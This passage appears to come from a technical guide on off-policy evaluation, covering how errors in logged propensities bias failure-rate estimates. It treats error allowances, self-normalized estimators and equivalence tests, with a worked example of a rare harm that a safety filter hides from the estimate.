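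In a log of 10,000 customer-service requests with 500 escalations, the estimated escalation rate has a standard error of about 4% of its value. Splitting the log into 20 request types leaves about 25 escalations in each, and the error rises to about 20%. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) found in simulations that estimated inverse propensities became noisier as the number of actions grew. An older method that uses worst-case weights then rated nearly every new policy unsafe and kept the existing one, while the paper's own method, which cancels first-order estimation errors, stayed stable. Free text has too many possible actions for this kind of estimation to work.

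*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) points out that even an unbiased propensity estimate can bias the result, because the weight divides by the propensity. Suppose the true propensity is 0.1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The estimate is correct on average, but its inverse averages 13.3 instead of 10.

More data helps when propensities must be estimated. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that, for its worst-case method, estimated propensities add an error that shrinks as they become more accurate. An outcome model also helps. *CASP* (2026), a method for choosing between two-stage recommendation systems, fits the propensity and outcome models on data separate from the rows it scores, and its value estimate is unbiased if either model is exact. The paper explicitly does not claim to solve the general problem of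 unknown propensities.

### Collecting a new log

A new log is the right choice when the old one lacks support or when nobody can reconstruct its propensities. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats propensities as known because the designer sets them. Randomization also ensures that nothing outside the log influenced the choice of action. Both advantages hold only if the software carries out the design, so the operator should run the quick checks on the first few hundred rows.

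The new behavior policy should resemble the target policy. In the experiments of *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), the risk of a poor estimate depended on how far the logging policy's choices were from the target's, not just on how random they were. Giving more probability to the actions the target would take is therefore better than raising the temperature everywhere. Some actions are too dangerous to randomize in live use, so the operator would have to test them in a sandbox.

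The old log can still be used alongside a new experiment. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines a large log with a small experiment that assigns the language model at random. In the log, the same user characteristics affect which model people choose and how they judge its output.

### The error allowance

Widening the bound is sound if the reviewer can justify a limit on the error in a whole trajectory's probability. Let $V$ be the target policy's true failure rate, and let $q(\tau)$ and $p(\tau)$ be the executed and recorded probabilities of trajectory $\tau$. With full support, the estimate has the expected value

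$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[r(\tau)\,\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right].$$

Suppose $\log(q/p)$ always lies between $-e$ and $e$. The ratio $q/p$ then lies between $\exp(-e)$ and $\exp(e)$. Since $r$ is never negative, replacing the ratio by its two limits gives

$$\exp(-e)\,V \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat V] \;\le\; \exp(e)\,V .$$

| $e$ | Expected estimate when the true rate is 1% | Upper bound of 1%, after widening |
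|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90% to 1.11% | 1.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.61% to 1.65% | 1.65% |
| 1 | 0.37% to 2.72% | 2.72% |

To widen an upper confidence limit, the reviewer multiplies it by $\exp(e)$. This covers recording errors, while the original limit already covers chance.

The allowance applies to the sum of the token errors, so $e = 0.1$ allows only 0.0002 per token over 500 tokens if the errors all have the same sign. The limit must hold for the executed probability $q$, not just for a recomputed one.

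Successful trajectories add nothing to the failure rate, so the limit $e$ only has to hold for trajectories that fail. If a share $\eta$ of the target's trajectories fail and also exceed the limit, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from $U$ to $\exp(e)\,U + \eta$. With $e = 0.1$, $U = 1\%$ and $\eta = 1\%$, the new bound is 2.11%, more than double $U$, so a limit that holds for 99% of trajectories can be too weak when the harm is rare.

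Sometimes the reviewer knows the direction of the error. If the log omits a top-p setting of 0.999 and no output exceeds 500 tokens, $q/p$ lies between 1 and 1.65. If the target policy also never picks the tokens that top-p removed, the expected estimate can be up to 65% too high but never too low, so an upper bound on the failure rate does not need to be widened.

### Self-normalized estimates

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, divide the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

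$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

This is the same as dividing the ordinary estimate by the average weight, as in the last column of the Criteo table. With correct propensities and full support, the result is somewhat biased in small samples but converges to the true rate. It always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, whereas the ordinary estimate may fall outside it.

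If every relevant weight is wrong by the same factor, the factor cancels in a self-normalized estimate. The faulty customer-service log has 500 escalations, each with a weight of 10, and 20 of them failed. The self-normalized estimate of the failure rate for "always escalate" is therefore 200/5,000, or 4%, which is correct.

The drawback of self-normalizing is that it hides the fault. The ordinary estimator gives "always escalate" a failure rate of 2% and a success rate of 48%. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 50%, which is the average weight. The self-normalized estimates are 4% and 96%, which add up to 100% in any log. Their standard error, about 0.9 percentage points, is also the same whether the weights are 10 or 20. The reviewer should therefore run the average-weight test before normalizing.

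Normalizing the weights does not cancel errors that vary with the outcome. Suppose the log overstates every token's log-probability by 0.01, and successful trajectories have 500 tokens while failed ones have 600. The failures' weights are then too small relative to the successes' by a factor of $\exp(1)$, or about 2.7, and a true failure rate of 4% is estimated as 1.5% after normalization.

Normalization also widens the error allowance, because errors in failures and successes can move the estimate in the same direction. The odds of failure can be off by a factor of $\exp(2e)$. For a true failure rate of 1% and $e = 1$, the self-normalized estimate could converge to anything from 0.14% to 6.9%. A reviewer who has evidence that the error is nearly constant can use a tighter limit.

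### Reporting a pass as an interval

A small log will pass almost any test, so a pass is not evidence that the propensities are correct. Suppose a log of 40 requests contains two escalations, but the recorded propensities imply four. The average weight for "always escalate" is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 1.7. The log passes because the interval includes 1, but the data are also compatible with recorded propensities that are twice the true values.

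An equivalence test rejects the log unless the data show that any deviation is small. The reviewer chooses the largest acceptable deviation, $\tau$, before seeing the results, and accepts the log only if the whole interval lies between $1-\tau$ and $1+\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a correct customer-service log needs about 11,700 records for a 90% chance of passing this test for "always escalate". The ordinary test needed only about 320 records to detect a halved propensity at three standard errors.

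Testing several target policies doesn't raise the risk of wrongly accepting a log if all of them must pass, but it does make a correct log more likely to fail. The tolerance should be based on the decision the estimate will inform. If the approval limit is a failure rate of 1% and the reviewer expects an upper bound of about 0.8%, the tolerance can allow an error factor of up to 1.25, or $e = 0.22$.

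A narrow interval around 1 doesn't mean the estimate is accurate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* compared common diagnostics with the actual error in 540 simulated settings. The correlations were −0.41 for effective sample size, 0.42 for missing support and 0.35 for the largest weight. These diagnostics helped identify risky logging situations, but within one situation they did not show which candidate policy's estimate to trust.

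Wrong propensities can also invalidate a formal guarantee. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) describes a method for certifying that a new dialogue policy is better than the old one. The method bets on the log, partly on outcomes and partly on the logged actions at the odds the behavior policy gave them, and it assumes those odds are known. If they are wrong, a bettor can profit from the recording error alone, as in the earlier betting example, and the method could certify an improvement that doesn't exist. A reviewer can guard against this by first betting on the actions alone and rejecting the log if that bet succeeds.

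### A rare harm

Suppose harmful actions make up 1% of the target policy's choices, and their executed propensity is half the recorded one. A filter that blocks half of all dangerous commands could cause this if the log keeps the model's own propensities. (If the target would run behind the same filter, the lower estimate is the right one for the two together.) If the propensities of the target's other actions are correct, the average weight is

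$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995 ,$$

but the estimated harm rate is 0.5%, half the true rate. With a standard deviation of 1 for the weights, the gap of 0.005 reaches three standard errors at $(3/0.005)^2$, or 360,000 records. Even then the test has only an even chance of detecting the fault, and a 90% chance takes about 730,000.

The average can be even less informative. The calculation assumes that the probability the harmful actions lost went to actions the target never takes. If it instead spreads proportionally over the target's other actions, and the recorded policy also gives harmful actions 1%, the average weight is exactly 1.

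This log would pass an equivalence test at any size if the tolerance were 0.01, which is too loose, because 0.995 is within 0.01 of 1. To limit the error in the harm estimate to 10%, the tolerance must be 10% of 1%, or 0.001. A correct log would then need about 13 million records for a 90% chance of passing.

Testing the harmful actions separately is far more efficient. If the reviewer can define these actions without looking at outcomes, and their recorded propensity is 1% in every row, the reviewer can detect the fault at three standard errors by counting them in about 3,600 records. Showing that their propensity is correct to within 10% still takes about 130,000 records. The reviewer can also recompute the propensity of every logged harmful action, since the ordinary harm estimate depends only on those rows, but this would not detect the filter. If the evidence rules out only errors larger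 than a factor of two, the error allowance is $e = 0.69$, and an upper bound of 0.5% on the harm rate becomes 1%.
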